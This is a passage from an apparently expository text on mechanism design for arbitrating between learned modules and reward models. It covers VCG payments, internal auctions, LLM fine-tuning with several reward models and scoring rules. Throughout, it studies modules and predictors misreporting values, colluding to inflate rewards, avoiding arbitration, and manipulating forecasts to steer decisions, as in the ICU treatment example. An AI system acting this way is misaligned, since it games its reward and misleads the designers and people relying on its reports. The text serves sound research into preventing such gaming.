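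As in the auctions, suitable prices can deter misreporting under the Nash solution in the hospital timetable. Suppose the designer knows that each module's true values for day and night add up to one. If module 2 reports 0.25 for day and 0.75 for night, the arbiter can give module 1 the day hours free and charge it −½ ln(1 − y) for a share y of the night. Module 1's misreport of 0.3 and 0.7 won it two sevenths of the night, which is worth 0.07 to it, but the charge for that share is 0.17. The scheme works only if the designer knows the scale of the values. If module 1's true values were ten times as large, the same share would be worth 0.71, so module 1 would still gain by misreporting.

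### Charging a fraction

The training code can multiply a module's reward instead of subtracting from it, which is hard to do with money. Partial Allocation cuts a module's hours to a fraction f. A designer could multiply the module's reward by f instead. Honest reporting would still be the module's best strategy, for the same reason, and the robot would carry out the full Nash solution.

Roberts's theorem does not rule this out, because the amount deducted depends on the reward the module actually collects as well as on the reports. *Social Choice with Non Quasi-linear Utilities* (Ma, Meir and Parkes, 2018) identifies the utility functions for which rules like VCG exist. Under these functions, the extra amount a participant would pay for one option over another does not depend on the other option's price. Multiplied rewards have this property if every value is positive and the charge is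 measured by the logarithm of f.

The designer needs an accurate zero point for the reward. The reward has to measure the module's gain over the disagreement outcome, and that gain must never be negative. The charge leaves the module with a fraction of its reward, so if the reward were negative, the charge would reduce the module's loss.

Ma and colleagues also showed that if participants may have any value-minus-payment utility, or one further kind that lacks the property, the only strategy-proof rules without lotteries are dictatorships at fixed prices. This result assumes that every option must be able to win, nobody receives a payment, and nobody does worse than getting their worst option free. Discounting could create such a utility in a machine, because a charge taken when a plan ends weighs less after a long plan than after a short one. A designer can avoid the problem by charging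 when the plan is chosen.

### Where the payments go

At the junction, B and C pay 8 points between them. Among people, someone would have to receive that money, but giving it to A, the obvious recipient because it lost, would reward A for overstating its claim. B and C each pay A's claim minus 6, so A could claim 11.9, still lose, and collect 11.8, which is more than winning is worth to it. Green and Laffont proved that, in general, a strategy-proof rule that always chooses efficiently cannot also make the payments add up to zero. Holmström called his own extension of their work a negative result for this reason.

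Economists have found partial remedies. *Mechanism Design* describes Ruggiero Cavallo's scheme for returning some of the money. In an auction with n bidders, each bidder gets back 1/n of the second-highest bid among the others, an amount its own bid cannot influence. The payments can sum to zero if honesty only has to be each bidder's best strategy on average, assuming the others are honest.

This problem mostly disappears inside a machine because the modules' rewards don't have to add up to a fixed total, so the 8 points can be discarded. The constraint returns if the designer gives modules a limited stock of tokens to pay one another with, as in some systems trained with bids.

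### The right to refuse

VCG can also leave a participant worse off than if it had stayed away. In the building map example, the map is worth 0.8 hours of work to each module and takes an hour to make. If that hour comes out of the delivery module's time, the map is worth −0.2 to deliveries and 0.8 to scrubbing. VCG makes the map and charges the scrubbing module 0.2. Understating no longer helps the delivery module, because it would pay 0.8 if it blocked the map by claiming −0.9. But it still loses 0.2 when it is honest, and a person in that position might refuse to take part.

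Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, studied a seller who owns one object and a buyer who may want it. Each knows only their own value for the object. The two values are independent, each could fall anywhere in some interval, and the intervals overlap. They showed that no procedure can make the trade happen exactly when the buyer values the object more while also meeting three conditions: honesty is best for each side on average, neither side expects to lose by taking part (since either can walk out), and no outsider adds money.

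When both values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the outsider would have to contribute at least 1/6 on average, which equals the average gain from trade. Without the subsidy, the best procedure allows a trade only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least a quarter, and it achieves about 84 per cent of the possible gain. A subsidy may not be needed when the values are not continuous. For example, if the seller's value can only be 1 or 4 and the buyer's only 0 or 3, a fixed price of 2 leads to every worthwhile trade and gives neither side a reason to lie.

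A designer can fund this subsidy by creating extra reward. Suppose module 1 starts with an hour that is worth 0.3 to it and 0.8 to module 2. In one of Ng and colleagues' solutions, the arbiter would charge module 2 the 0.3 and credit module 1 with 0.8. Module 2 gets the hour, both modules report honestly, and the created reward covers the 0.5 difference. However, the modules could exploit this scheme if the same network produces both reports, or if training rewards them jointly. If module 2 raised its claim to 100, module 1 would receive 100, and they could raise their combined reward without limit in this way.

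Modules normally cannot opt out, so the designer may not need the subsidy. But a module that loses reward at every decision can learn to avoid taking part, either by ending the run early, if its actions can do that, or by steering the robot away from situations that call for arbitration. Adding a fixed bonus to each decision would remove that incentive, but too large a bonus would reward the module for prolonging the run. Where separate companies supply the modules and can withdraw them, the companies can refuse to take part.

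### Decisions in sequence

When modules make many decisions in a row, a module reporting honestly has to account for the future, including future payments. Ng and colleagues give the example of two agents at the mouth of a narrow tunnel that leads to a treasure worth 100 to the first and 90 to the second. If both report those values, the first wins, pays 90 and keeps 10. But if the first subtracts the 90 it expects to pay and reports 10, while the second still reports 90, the second wins and pays 10, even though the treasure is worth more to the first.

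An arbiter could easily count the current payment twice when it uses a trained module's Q-values as reports. This happens if the module's training reward already has the payments subtracted, because its Q-values are then net of them. In Ng and colleagues' solution, each agent reports its expected reward minus the payments it expects at later steps, without subtracting the current payment. They prove that this is the best report at every step provided the other agents do the same, which is a weaker guarantee than strategy-proofness.

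The charges are also harder to compute, because each depends on how well the others would have done without the module, under a policy that the system never carries out. In *Learning Dynamic Mechanisms in Unknown Environments*, Lyu, Meng and colleagues (2022) had the system first explore the environment without pursuing any reward, so that the data would cover policies it will not use. This slows learning, but they proved that in their setting no method could do better in the long run, apart from constant and logarithmic factors. A participant can still gain from lying in the early rounds, but the gain per round shrinks towards zero, so their charges make honesty best only in the limit.

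### The units objection

VCG stops a module from overstating its value, but that value is still measured in the module's own reward units. Suppose A's programmer had scored everything 30 per cent higher. Going left would then be worth 13 to A instead of 10, so A would truthfully report 13, win, pay 12 and keep 1. Under the original scoring, A would have lost 2 points by reporting 13, although its preferences were the same.

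Ma and colleagues write a participant's utility as v − αz, where z is the payment and α, the participant's sensitivity to money, is the exchange rate between payment and reward. Multiplying a module's rewards by ten has the same effect on its choices as cutting α to a tenth. Payments then matter less to the module, so it wins more often. A person's α gives some information about how much they want an outcome compared with everything else they could buy, but a module's α doesn't, because the module has nothing else to buy.

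A designer can restore the original result by putting a weight of 1/1.3 on A's report, but has to know that 1/1.3 is the right number. Rescaling the true rewards to a common range is just another way to stipulate the exchange rate between the modules' rewards.

Payments therefore suit a designer who has already decided how many deliveries a clean corridor is worth, and needs the modules to report accurately how many deliveries or clean corridors a plan will bring. They don't help a designer who chose bargaining to avoid that decision, because subtracting payments generally leads back to a weighted sum, by Roberts's theorem and Mishra and Sen's extension. Multiplying rewards by a fraction avoids the need for an exchange rate between deliveries and clean corridors, but requires a disagreement point.

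### One language model, several reward models

*Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) applies these ideas to a platform that fine-tunes one language model for several groups. Each group reports its size and a reward model, which scores possible responses. Training maximises the groups' average scores, weighted by size, minus a penalty for moving away from the original model. The groups consist of people, but they compete through their reward models to shape one system, much as modules do.

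Without payments, a group can nearly always gain by lying, unless it likes all responses equally. If it gives even its least favourite response a score above zero, it can gain by reporting a lower score for that response, whatever the other groups report. This assumes that the trained model still produces every response with some probability. If the lowest score is already zero, Sun and colleagues give a further condition under which some lie helps the group, and argue that this condition will usually hold.

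Suppose the original model has two possible responses, X and Y, and produces them equally often. Group 1 scores them 1 and 0.5, group 2 scores them 0.5 and 1, and each group has one member. With the usual penalty (the Kullback-Leibler divergence, here with a coefficient of 1), honest reports leave the model unchanged, and each group's average score is 0.75. If group 1 reports a score of 0 for Y, the model produces X 62 per cent of the time and group 1's true average rises to 0.81.

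The payment rule is VCG, except that the arbiter includes the training penalty when it calculates how much worse off a group's presence makes the others. In the example, group 1 pays 0.03 and ends up with 0.72 if it is honest, but pays 0.12 and ends up with 0.69 if it lies. Sun and colleagues proved that the rule is strategy-proof for both scores and group sizes, and that no honest group ends up with less than zero. For common penalties, any other strategy-proof payments differ from these only by amounts that do not depend on the group's own report. The method works only when the objective is a sum, so it does not cover training that maximises the Nash product or the score of the worst-off group.

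If each score the arbiter uses is within ε of the reported one, a group of w members can gain at most 2wε by misreporting its reward model. Computing the payments is a bigger problem than these errors, because each group's payment requires another full training run without that group. Sun and colleagues suggest two shortcuts. The designer can search for the best alternative among models saved during the main run, which needs no extra training but makes the payment depend slightly on the group's own report. Or the designer can stop the extra runs early, which keeps honest reporting the best strategy but can produce negative payments.

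The experiments tested the rule on Llama-2 7B, a small language model, with two pairs of objectives: harmlessness against humour in an assistant, and faithfulness against overall quality in summaries. To save computation, the arbiter chose from a fixed list of models, each made by blending the weights of models trained on a single objective. Groups could lie by overstating their size or by subtracting some of the rival's scores from their own. Groups gained from both lies when there were no payments, but with payments, honest reports did best in every case.

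The second finding had to hold because VCG is strategy-proof over any fixed list of options. The first is more informative because it shows that crude lies can shift a real model enough to be worthwhile. The experimenters chose the lies, so the tests do not show whether modules trained under these payments would learn to report honestly.

The units objection also applies here. The reward models scored responses on different scales, so Sun and colleagues rescaled each to run from 0 to 1. This rescaling determines how much harmlessness a given gain in humour can offset. An outlying score on one objective would reduce that objective's influence, as the doomsday option reduced utilitarianism's influence under variance voting.

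Related work on language models uses other methods. Paul Dütting and colleagues designed a way to combine preferences in which a higher bid brings more influence, but they did not address false reports of the preferences themselves. Thomas Kleine Buening and colleagues later changed the training objective so that reporting honestly is approximately the best strategy.

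## Auctions for control in trained systems

Every few steps, an arbiter can auction the right to choose the next action. *Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2025) calls a learning system that chooses its actions through an internal market a "market-based agent". In some of these systems, the modules learn their bids by reinforcement learning, so experiments can show which misreports training produces.

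### Buying and selling states

Chang, Kaushik and colleagues (2020), in *Decentralized Reinforcement Learning*, built a system with one module for each action. At every step the modules bid in a second-price auction. The winner carries out its action, collects any reward, and sells the resulting state to the winner of the next auction. Its profit is

reward + γ × (highest bid at the next step) − (second-highest bid at this step),

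where γ is the discount on later rewards. The losers get zero.

Suppose the hospital robot has to load a trolley and then drive it to a ward, and the delivery earns a reward of 10. Loading earns nothing by itself. But if the driving module bids 10 for the loaded trolley, the loading module receives that bid, so loading is also worth 10 (ignoring the discount).

Chang and colleagues proved that it is a Nash equilibrium for every module to bid the optimal Q-value of its action, which is the whole system's expected reward from taking that action and acting optimally afterwards. The best action then always gets the highest bid, so the system behaves optimally. If the task has a fixed number of steps, this is also the only equilibrium left after repeatedly discarding weakly dominated strategies, those that never do better than some alternative and sometimes do worse.

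Inflated bids can also form an equilibrium, as they can under the VCG rule. If winning is worth 1 to one module and 2 to another, the first can bid 100 while the second bids 0. The first then wins and pays nothing, while the second would have to pay 100 to win instead.

Selling states adds another problem, because one module's bid is another module's income. Chang and colleagues compared three payment rules. Here is what each does if the robot has only one driving module and no other module bids for the loaded trolley:

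| Rule | Driver pays | Loader receives | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second-price | Second-highest bid | Driver's bid | The driver can bid 100 for free, which makes loading look worth 100 |
| Credit-conserving | Second-highest bid | Second-highest bid | The loader gets nothing |
| First-price | Its own bid | Driver's bid | The driver bids as little as it can, and the loader gets almost nothing |

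Their remedy was to give every module a copy that performs the same action. Two identical driving modules both value the loaded trolley at 10. If both bid 10, the winner pays 10 and the loader receives 10 under all three rules.

In theory, copies do not remove every bad equilibrium, since one module could still bid 100 while its copy and all the others bid 0. In the main experiments, however, each module and its copy shared a neural network, so a network that learned to bid 100 would usually have to pay about 100. Chang and colleagues also tried copies with separate networks and found little difference in overall performance.

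### What those modules learned to bid

The simplest test was a single choice among four actions with rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. The experimenters left out some modules at random each round so that the weaker ones sometimes won and could learn the value of winning. Modules with copies learned bids close to the true rewards. Without copies, second-price bids were more spread out, because a module that wins comfortably gains little by bidding its exact value.

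A longer task had six positions in a row and gave a reward of 0.8 for reaching the far end within 20 steps. Without copies, bids fell to nearly zero under both the credit-conserving and the first-price rules, and the system failed to find the best policy. With copies, the modules passed the reward back along the row, and the credit-conserving rule produced the more accurate bids. Under the ordinary second-price rule, bids were close to the true values with or without copies, but the module for moving left still outbid the one for moving right. When actions have similar values, small errors in the bids can change which module wins.

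Honest bids can also lead to a bad policy if the payments pass back too little of the later reward. In another task, the system could stay where it was for a reward of 0.3, or move away for 0.5 and then earn more by coming back. Under the credit-conserving rule without copies, the second-highest bid in the auction after moving away was zero, so the module for moving away would receive no income from that auction and bid 0.5. The module for staying would be paid by the next winner, so it bid about 0.8. As a result, the system never moved, although each module bid exactly what winning was worth to it.

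Chang and colleagues used three to five training runs per experiment. In larger tests, their system adapted faster than a single learner when the reward moved to a different goal. It also learned to rotate and shift images of digits until a fixed classifier could recognize them, averaging a score of 0.93 out of 1.

These modules competed for profit, but their objectives did not conflict. All the reward came from one shared task, and the designer had already decided what that task was worth. *Modularity in Reinforcement Learning via Algorithmic Independence in Credit Assignment* (2021) classifies the method as a form of temporal-difference learning, a standard way for a single agent to estimate the value of its actions. Such a market can help the hospital robot decide whether to load or drive, but not how many deliveries to give up for a clean corridor.

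### Markets of language models

Gemp, Trivedi and colleagues (2026) adapted the method to language models that take turns working on a task in *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions*. The language models stay fixed, and a small network for each one learns how much to bid. Gemp and colleagues object to copying models because it drives the winner's profit to zero, which gives nobody a reason to take part or to let others copy their model. This objection is serious when separate companies own the models, but a designer who owns all the modules can copy them freely and doesn't need to let them profit.

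They therefore relied on competitors that do similar work at different costs. In a simulated chain of translations with one bidder per link, the first-price market collapsed because the sole buyer at a link lowered its bid towards zero, so the earlier translators could not cover their costs. The market worked for two of the four learning methods with two competitors per link, and for all of them with four competitors.

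Winning bidders in these markets misreport by design, because a first-price auction rewards bidding below value. Bids can also be too low for a reason unrelated to incentives. Gemp and colleagues compared proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used reinforcement learning method, with a simpler rule that lowers a module's bids after a win and raises them after a loss. On a research task, the market solved 73 per cent of problems with the simpler rule and 40 per cent with PPO.

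Their explanation is that this version of PPO compares each profit with the module's recent average. As rivals raise their bids, profits shrink, so even a winning bid's profit falls below that average, and training pushes bids down when they should go up. This is an estimation error rather than a misreport, although both produce a bid below value.

The market of small models came close to the 79 per cent solved by a much larger model working alone, at about a tenth of the cost. The small model working alone solved 48 per cent. For the second-price and credit-conserving auctions, Gemp and colleagues fixed each bid at the module's estimated value, so those runs do not test whether trained modules would bid truthfully. Gemp and colleagues also leave collusion and malicious bidding to future work.

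In *Economy of Minds* (Qi, Su and colleagues, 2026), agents have fixed bids rather than learned ones. A newcomer receives a bid just above the highest rival bid in the first auction it can enter, so it is certain to get a trial. Each winner pays its bid to the previous winner, and agents that run out of money are removed. An agent that bids too much therefore goes bankrupt instead of learning to bid less.

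On a set of mathematics problems, the market averaged 44 per cent across runs and reached 57 per cent in its best run, compared with 52 per cent for a single agent without the restrictions placed on the market's members. In a financial research task, most of the benefit seems to come from replacing failed agents rather than from the bidding, since removing the replacement step lowered the average score from 52.5 to 26, while removing the auctions lowered it to 48.

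### One policy per objective

The modules in Shabadi and Mallik's system have conflicting objectives. When two hungry cats are at opposite ends of the shelter, each cat's module would steer the robot toward its own cat. At regular intervals, every module bids between 0 and a cap β, and the highest bidder controls the robot for the next few steps. The arbiter breaks ties at random.

Training subtracts a penalty of ρ times the bid from a module's reward, where ρ is between 0 and 1. Under Winner-Pays, the penalty applies only to the winner, and bids are whole numbers. Under All-Pay, it applies to every module, and in the theory bids can be any number up to the cap. No module receives the penalties, so modules have no income to inflate, unlike when they sell states.

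What a module should be willing to pay depends on its control gain,

Gᵢ = Vᵢ(win) − Vᵢ(lose).

Vᵢ(win) is the total reward module i can expect if it controls the next interval and all modules play their equilibrium strategies afterwards. Vᵢ(lose) is the same total if the interval is instead controlled by the rival whose actions would be worst for module i. A module can therefore have a large reward at stake but a small control gain. For example, if all the hungry cats are in the same corner, each module loses little when another one steers.

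Shabadi and Mallik proved one theorem for each payment rule, both about a single auction:

- **Winner-Pays:** Suppose the largest possible penalty, ρβ, exceeds every module's control gain, and the largest gain exceeds the next largest by more than ρ. Then the module with the largest gain wins in every pure equilibrium, meaning one in which no module randomises its bid.
- **All-Pay:** Suppose there are at least three modules, and the largest gain G₁ is above the second-largest G₂, which is above all the others. Then no pure equilibrium exists. In the only equilibrium, the modules randomise, and the module with the largest gain wins with probability 1 − G₂/(2G₁).

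Suppose the hospital robot's delivery, scrubbing and battery modules have control gains of 10, 6 and 2. Under All-Pay, the delivery module wins with probability 1 − 6/20 = 0.7. It picks its bid at random so that its penalty is uniformly distributed between 0 and 6. The scrubbing module bids zero 40 per cent of the time and otherwise picks its bid the same way. The battery module always bids zero.

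No module can do better by accepting a different penalty. If the delivery module accepts a penalty of c, it wins with probability 0.4 + c/10, so its expected profit is 10 × (0.4 + c/10) − c = 4 whatever c it picks. The scrubbing module breaks even on average because winning 30 per cent of the auctions earns it 1.8 per auction, which equals its average penalty.

The robot therefore serves the less urgent objective in 30 per cent of auctions. If scrubbing had a gain of 9, it would do so in 45 per cent, but each wrong choice would do less harm.

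The Winner-Pays proof does not cover tied bids, and the theorem can fail when bids tie. Suppose ρ is 0.5, the cap is 2, and two modules have control gains of 0.9 and 0.3, which satisfies all the theorem's conditions. If both bid 0, the module with the larger gain wins half the time, for an expected profit of 0.45. Bidding 1 would guarantee a win but reduce its profit to 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. The other module would lose 0.2 by bidding 1. Neither gains by raising its bid, so this is a pure equilibrium in which chance decides the winner. A slightly stronger condition, that the largest gain must lead by more than 2ρ, rules out such ties and repairs the theorem.

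The All-Pay theorem also requires a bid cap high enough to allow its equilibrium bids. The largest penalty in the example is 6, so ρβ must be at least 6.

For a simpler setting with fixed targets, known travel times and deadlines, Shabadi and Mallik connect the auction to a scheduling rule called least slack time first, under which the robot pursues the target with the least time to spare. If one target will be missed unless the robot sets off now, and all the others can wait, that target's module has the largest control gain. It wins under Winner-Pays if the penalty is small enough and there is no tie, and it is more likely than not to win under All-Pay.

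### Urgent modules win without bidding their value

Shabadi and Mallik describe the penalty as a way to enforce truthful bidding, meaning that a module bids high only if the reward outweighs the penalty. Strictly honest bidding would require the penalty attached to a module's bid, ρ times the bid, to equal the module's control gain. Neither theorem shows that the two are equal, and in both equilibria the bids differ from the gains.

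In the hospital robot example, control is worth 10 to the delivery module, 6 to the scrubbing module and 2 to the battery module. Under Winner-Pays with ρ at 0.5, an honest delivery module would bid 20 and incur a penalty of 10, which cancels its gain. In one equilibrium, it bids 12 and the scrubbing module bids 11. The delivery module then incurs a penalty of 6 and has a net gain of 4, and the scrubbing module cannot benefit by bidding more. Under All-Pay, the battery module bids zero despite its potential gain of 2, and the other two choose their bids at random.

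The arbiter can thus use the bids to identify which module is probably the most urgent, but not to infer how urgent it is. This is enough to choose which module takes control next, though an arbiter that added up the bids or computed a bargain from them would need the degree of urgency as well. A second-price rule would let the arbiter infer it within a single auction, but Shabadi and Mallik did not test one.

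### The experiments

The cat feeder is a simulated robot on a grid of 30 by 30 squares. Each cat has its own module, which gains 50 points when the cat is fed and loses 50 if the cat leaves after 200 steps without food. In the Atari games Assault and Air-raid, each enemy ship has its own module, and there are up to three ships. Shabadi and Mallik trained the modules with PPO and compared them with a single policy, also trained with PPO, and with deep W-learning. Deep W-learning is a neural-network version of Humphrys's rule in which a formula sets each module's urgency score.

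The table gives average scores over ten training runs, with standard deviations in brackets. The cat feeder score is the number of cats fed minus the number missed, and its single-policy entry is the best of three versions.

| Method | Cat feeder | Assault | Air-raid |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-Pay | 72.5 (4.2) | 577 (43) | 3,870 (77) |
| Winner-Pays | 49.4 (4.2) | 556 (29) | 3,903 (90) |
| Single policy | −14.2 (41.9) | 359 (26) | 3,549 (1,170) |
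| Deep W-learning | −10.3 (2.4) | 311 (160) | 2,438 (626) |

The auctions clearly did better than the single policy in the cat feeder and Assault. In Air-raid, the single policy's average was only 9 per cent below the best auction's, and its results varied so much between runs that a few bad ones may explain the difference. Shabadi and Mallik suggest that the single policy struggles to work out which of its actions earned which reward. It did best in Air-raid, where it saw four frames at a time instead of one.

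Part of the modules' advantage in the cat feeder may come from more helpful rewards. Each module received a small reward for moving towards its own cat. A single policy has no cat of its own, so the experimenters tried rewarding it for approaching the nearest cat or the one due to leave soonest. Shabadi and Mallik reasonably count the easier reward design as a benefit of modules, but the difference in rewards means the scores do not isolate the effect of the auction.

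Deep W-learning probably failed because a module loses little by giving up control for one turn in a long episode with many similar cats, so the modules' scores were of little use for choosing which module should act.

The most direct evidence on misreporting comes from a version of the cat feeder without the penalty. All the modules learned to overbid, as expected when higher bids carry no penalty, and the system performed worse. A very large penalty also reduced performance, because modules stopped competing for control. The system needed at least two bid levels to perform well, but a few were enough.

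With the normal penalty, bids varied with the task. In Assault, where targets do not expire, most bids were zero. In Air-raid, where new ships keep arriving, the modules often bid the maximum. In the cat feeder, bids were spread fairly evenly from 0 to 6 under Winner-Pays, but most were low under All-Pay. These patterns are consistent with bids following urgency. However, Shabadi and Mallik did not compare individual bids with control gains, so the experiments do not show how closely bids match those gains.

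The theorems also do not cover these settings in the most urgent situations. In the cat feeder, bids were capped at 6 and penalized at 0.1 per unit, so the largest possible penalty was 0.6. For a cat about to leave, the difference between winning and losing control can be close to 100. If two cats are about to leave, the penalty is too small to deter either module from making the top bid, and chance decides between them even if one has much more to lose. When every cat has plenty of time left, losing a turn of five steps matters much less, and the condition on the cap may hold.

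All the modules shared one neural network, which received each module's own target as an input and learned from each module's own reward. This speeds up training, and a system trained with eight cats still worked well with up to fourteen. But it also meant no module could learn faster than its rivals or develop its own bidding strategy. Modules from different programmers might find ways to exploit each other that these copies did not.

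### Many moderate claims against one urgent claim

Shabadi and Mallik point out that the auction can reduce total reward by giving control to the most urgent module. Suppose one hungry cat sits alone in a corner and four others are together in the opposite corner. Control is worth 10 to the lone cat's module and about 6 to each of the other cats' modules. Going to the group is worth about 24 in total, but the lone cat's module wins under Winner-Pays because each module bids only for itself. The VCG rule would avoid this by comparing the total reported value of each plan. Shabadi and Mallik propose to include the urgency of groups in later versions, perhaps through majority voting.

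Shabadi and Mallik also restrict the method to objectives of one family, such as reaching a target. Every cat is worth the same 50 points, so the designer doesn't have to choose an exchange rate between objectives. If the objectives were deliveries and scrubbing, a module's gain from control would depend on how its programmer scaled its rewards. Any payment taken from a module's reward has the same problem. For mixed families, they suggest a fixed order of priority in some cases, with safety ahead of everything else. That would settle some conflicts without a common unit, but not conflicts between objectives of equal rank.

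### Budgets with a guarantee

In *Auction-Based Scheduling* (Avni, Mallik and Sadhukhan, 2023), two modules bid tokens instead of reward, and their tokens always add up to 1. At every step both bid, and the higher bidder chooses the next move and gives its bid to the other module. The modules compute their bids from a map of the task instead of learning them. Each objective is a condition that a robot's path either meets or fails, such as reaching a certain room.

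Each module has a threshold, the share of tokens above which it can meet its objective whatever the other module does. When the objective is to reach a target, the threshold is 0 at a target and 1 at a dead end. At any other point, it is the average of the highest and lowest thresholds among the possible next points.

Suppose the hospital robot takes a left or right corridor and then enters one of two rooms. The left corridor leads to rooms A and B, and the right corridor to rooms C and D. The delivery module needs A, B or D, and the scrubbing module needs B or C. In the left corridor, either room will do for the delivery module, so its threshold is 0. In the right corridor, it must win the next auction, so its threshold is ½. Its threshold at the start is the average of these two, ¼. The scrubbing module must win the final auction in either corridor, so its threshold is ½ throughout.

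The two thresholds add up to 0.75. If the designer gives the delivery module 0.35 and the scrubbing module 0.65, each has more than it needs. The delivery module bids 0.25 for the left corridor, and the scrubbing module, which has no preference yet, bids nothing. The delivery module now has 0.10 of the tokens and the scrubbing module has 0.90. In the corridor, the scrubbing module bids 0.5 and chooses room B, which satisfies both modules.

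Avni and colleagues proved that a pair of modules with such guarantees exists exactly when the two thresholds at the start add up to less than 1. In one of their grid examples the thresholds were 0.875 and 0.125, and the method failed because the sum was exactly 1.

This guarantee holds even if the modules bid dishonestly. If the scrubbing module bids 0.3 to force the robot into the right corridor, it pays those tokens to the delivery module, which then has 0.65 and can secure room D, so the bid harms only the scrubbing module. The designer also needs no exchange rate between the objectives, because tokens have value only in later auctions. However, the designer must know the map and state each objective as a condition to meet, which rules out objectives such as "as many deliveries as possible".

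When the thresholds add up to 1 or more, Avni and colleagues let each module assume that the other will never make its own objective impossible if another move would avoid that. Under this assumption, suitable modules always exist if the two objectives are compatible and every point on the map has at most two exits. This weaker guarantee fails if the other module bids or moves irrationally, as it might early in training.

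With more than two modules, what a module can guarantee depends on how its rivals' tokens are divided as well as on its own share. *Multi-Player Discrete-Bidding Games; Determinacy, Equilibria, and Complexity* (Avni and Murra, 2026) gives an example with eleven tokens, where the winner of each auction divides its payment equally among the others. Module 1 has three tokens and must win one of two auctions against two rivals working together. If the rivals have four tokens each, one of them bids four and wins. Module 1 then has five tokens, but the other rival has six and wins the second auction. If one rival has all eight tokens and the other has none, module 1 can always win one of the two auctions.

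Avni and Murra proved that with whole-number bids and suitable rules for ties and rounding, either a given group of modules can guarantee its objective or the remaining modules can prevent it. This allows auction-based scheduling to extend to three or more objectives, and they show a small example with three. Working out which side wins is PSPACE-hard, so no fast general method is known. The problem is still manageable for a robot with three modules and ten tokens, because there are only 66 ways to divide the tokens at each point on the map.

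## Checking reports against outcomes and internals

Payments penalize false reports. An arbiter can also try to check whether a report is true, but how much it can check depends on what the report is about. Suppose the delivery module reports that the robot will make nine deliveries during the day hours, and that one delivery matters as much as three clean corridors. By evening, the arbiter can count the deliveries in the robot's log, but it can't use the log to check how much a delivery is worth.

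Many reports mix the two kinds of claim. A module that sends a Q-value of 8 predicts how much reward the training code will give it. Later reward can show that this prediction was wrong, but it can't determine the exchange rate between the module's units and another module's.

### Promises backed by wealth

Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, describe an agent that faces a long series of decisions and learns whose advice to trust. The advice comes from hypotheses, which are rules that recommend an option in each decision and promise a reward between 0 and 1. In every round the agent holds an auction:

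1. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, or its whole wealth if that is less.
2. The agent follows the highest bidder's recommendation and takes the bid as its own estimate of the coming reward.
3. The winner pays its bid and keeps the reward that the agent actually obtains.
4. Every hypothesis receives a small allowance, and the total handed out per round shrinks towards zero.

Suppose one hypothesis always sends the hospital robot by the lift and promises 0.9, although the lift yields 0.5. Another sends it up the ramp and accurately promises 0.6. Both start with a wealth of 1.5.

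| Round | Lift: wealth | Lift: bid | Ramp: bid | Winner | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.9 | 0.6 | Lift | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 0.6 | Lift | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.6 | Lift | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 | Ramp | 0.6 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 | Ramp | 0.6 |

The lift hypothesis bid a total of 2.5 over its three wins and earned 1.5, so its wealth fell by 1.0. It still promises 0.9 in round 4, but it no longer has enough wealth to cover that amount.

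The table leaves out the allowance. If each hypothesis received 0.02 a round from round 4 on, the lift hypothesis could outbid its rival again in round 10. It would lose its savings and then win about one round in six. As the allowance shrinks, these wins become rarer but never stop, so a hypothesis that gave bad advice at first can still recover if its advice improves.

Oesterheld and colleagues require two things of a rational agent. Its estimates must not exceed its rewards on average in the long run. If a hypothesis keeps predicting a higher reward than the agent's own estimate, the agent must also keep testing it, and may go on rejecting it only if the rewards in those tests fall further and further short of the predictions. They prove that the auction meets both requirements. They also prove that if an agent meets them and could easily have identified an option as guaranteeing some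 reward, it will earn at least that much on average in the limit. For options with random rewards, the same holds for the mean reward.

Overestimation is limited because no hypothesis can spend more than it has. The total of the winning bids can therefore exceed the total of the rewards by no more than the wealth the agent has handed out. With Oesterheld and colleagues' example allowance and no starting wealth, the average overestimate is at most 0.085 after 100 rounds and 0.0016 after 10,000.

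There is no comparable bound on how soon good advice is tried. In the same example, the i-th hypothesis on the list receives 1/(n × i²) in round n, so the tenth would need more than 10²⁵ rounds to accumulate 0.6. A designer with three modules can give each a useful starting wealth, but the theorems don't guarantee anything about any particular finite run.

The auction also penalizes overpromising much more than underpromising. A hypothesis that can deliver 0.8 may bid 0.61, beat the ramp and keep the 0.19 difference every time. In the theory this doesn't last, because the list contains every rule that a computer can evaluate quickly enough, including one that makes the same recommendation and promises more. A robot with a few modules has no such rival unless the designer supplies one, as Chang and colleagues did with their copies.

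The method makes two further assumptions that matter for modules. First, the agent counts only the reward in the current round, so a route that earns little now but leaves the robot well placed for the next job looks like bad advice. Second, all hypotheses make predictions about the same reward, so the method finds the module that predicts best but does not resolve the conflict between objectives.

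### Forecasts for plans that never happen

The robot carries out only one plan at a time, so only that plan's forecast can be checked against the log. This gives even a module that has no objective of its own, and is trained only to predict accurately, an incentive to misreport.

Suppose a predictor correctly estimates that a delivery has a 50% chance of arriving on time by the main corridor and a 25% chance by the basement. The arbiter picks the route with the higher reported chance, then scores the predictor by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome. If the predictor reports both estimates accurately, the robot takes the main corridor and the expected score is −0.69. If it instead reports 20% for the main corridor and 25% for the basement, the robot takes the basement and the expected score rises to −0.56, because an outcome with a 25% chance is easier to predict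 than one with a 50% chance. The score doesn't penalize the false report about the main corridor because the robot never tries that route.

Hudson (2025), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, takes these numbers from Othman and Sandholm, who proved in 2010 that with a single predictor, no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike lets the arbiter always pick its preferred action. Hudson's own example is an intensive care unit where a group of patients has a 90% chance of dying without extra care and a 20% chance with it. The predictor scores best by reporting the true 90% for no extra care and claiming an even higher risk with extra care, so the unit withholds the treatment and the 90% forecast proves accurate.

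Hudson's remedy is to use at least two predictors and give each its ordinary score minus the average of the others', so the resulting scores add up to zero. A predictor no longer gains by steering the robot towards a predictable route, because doing so raises its rivals' ordinary scores just as much.

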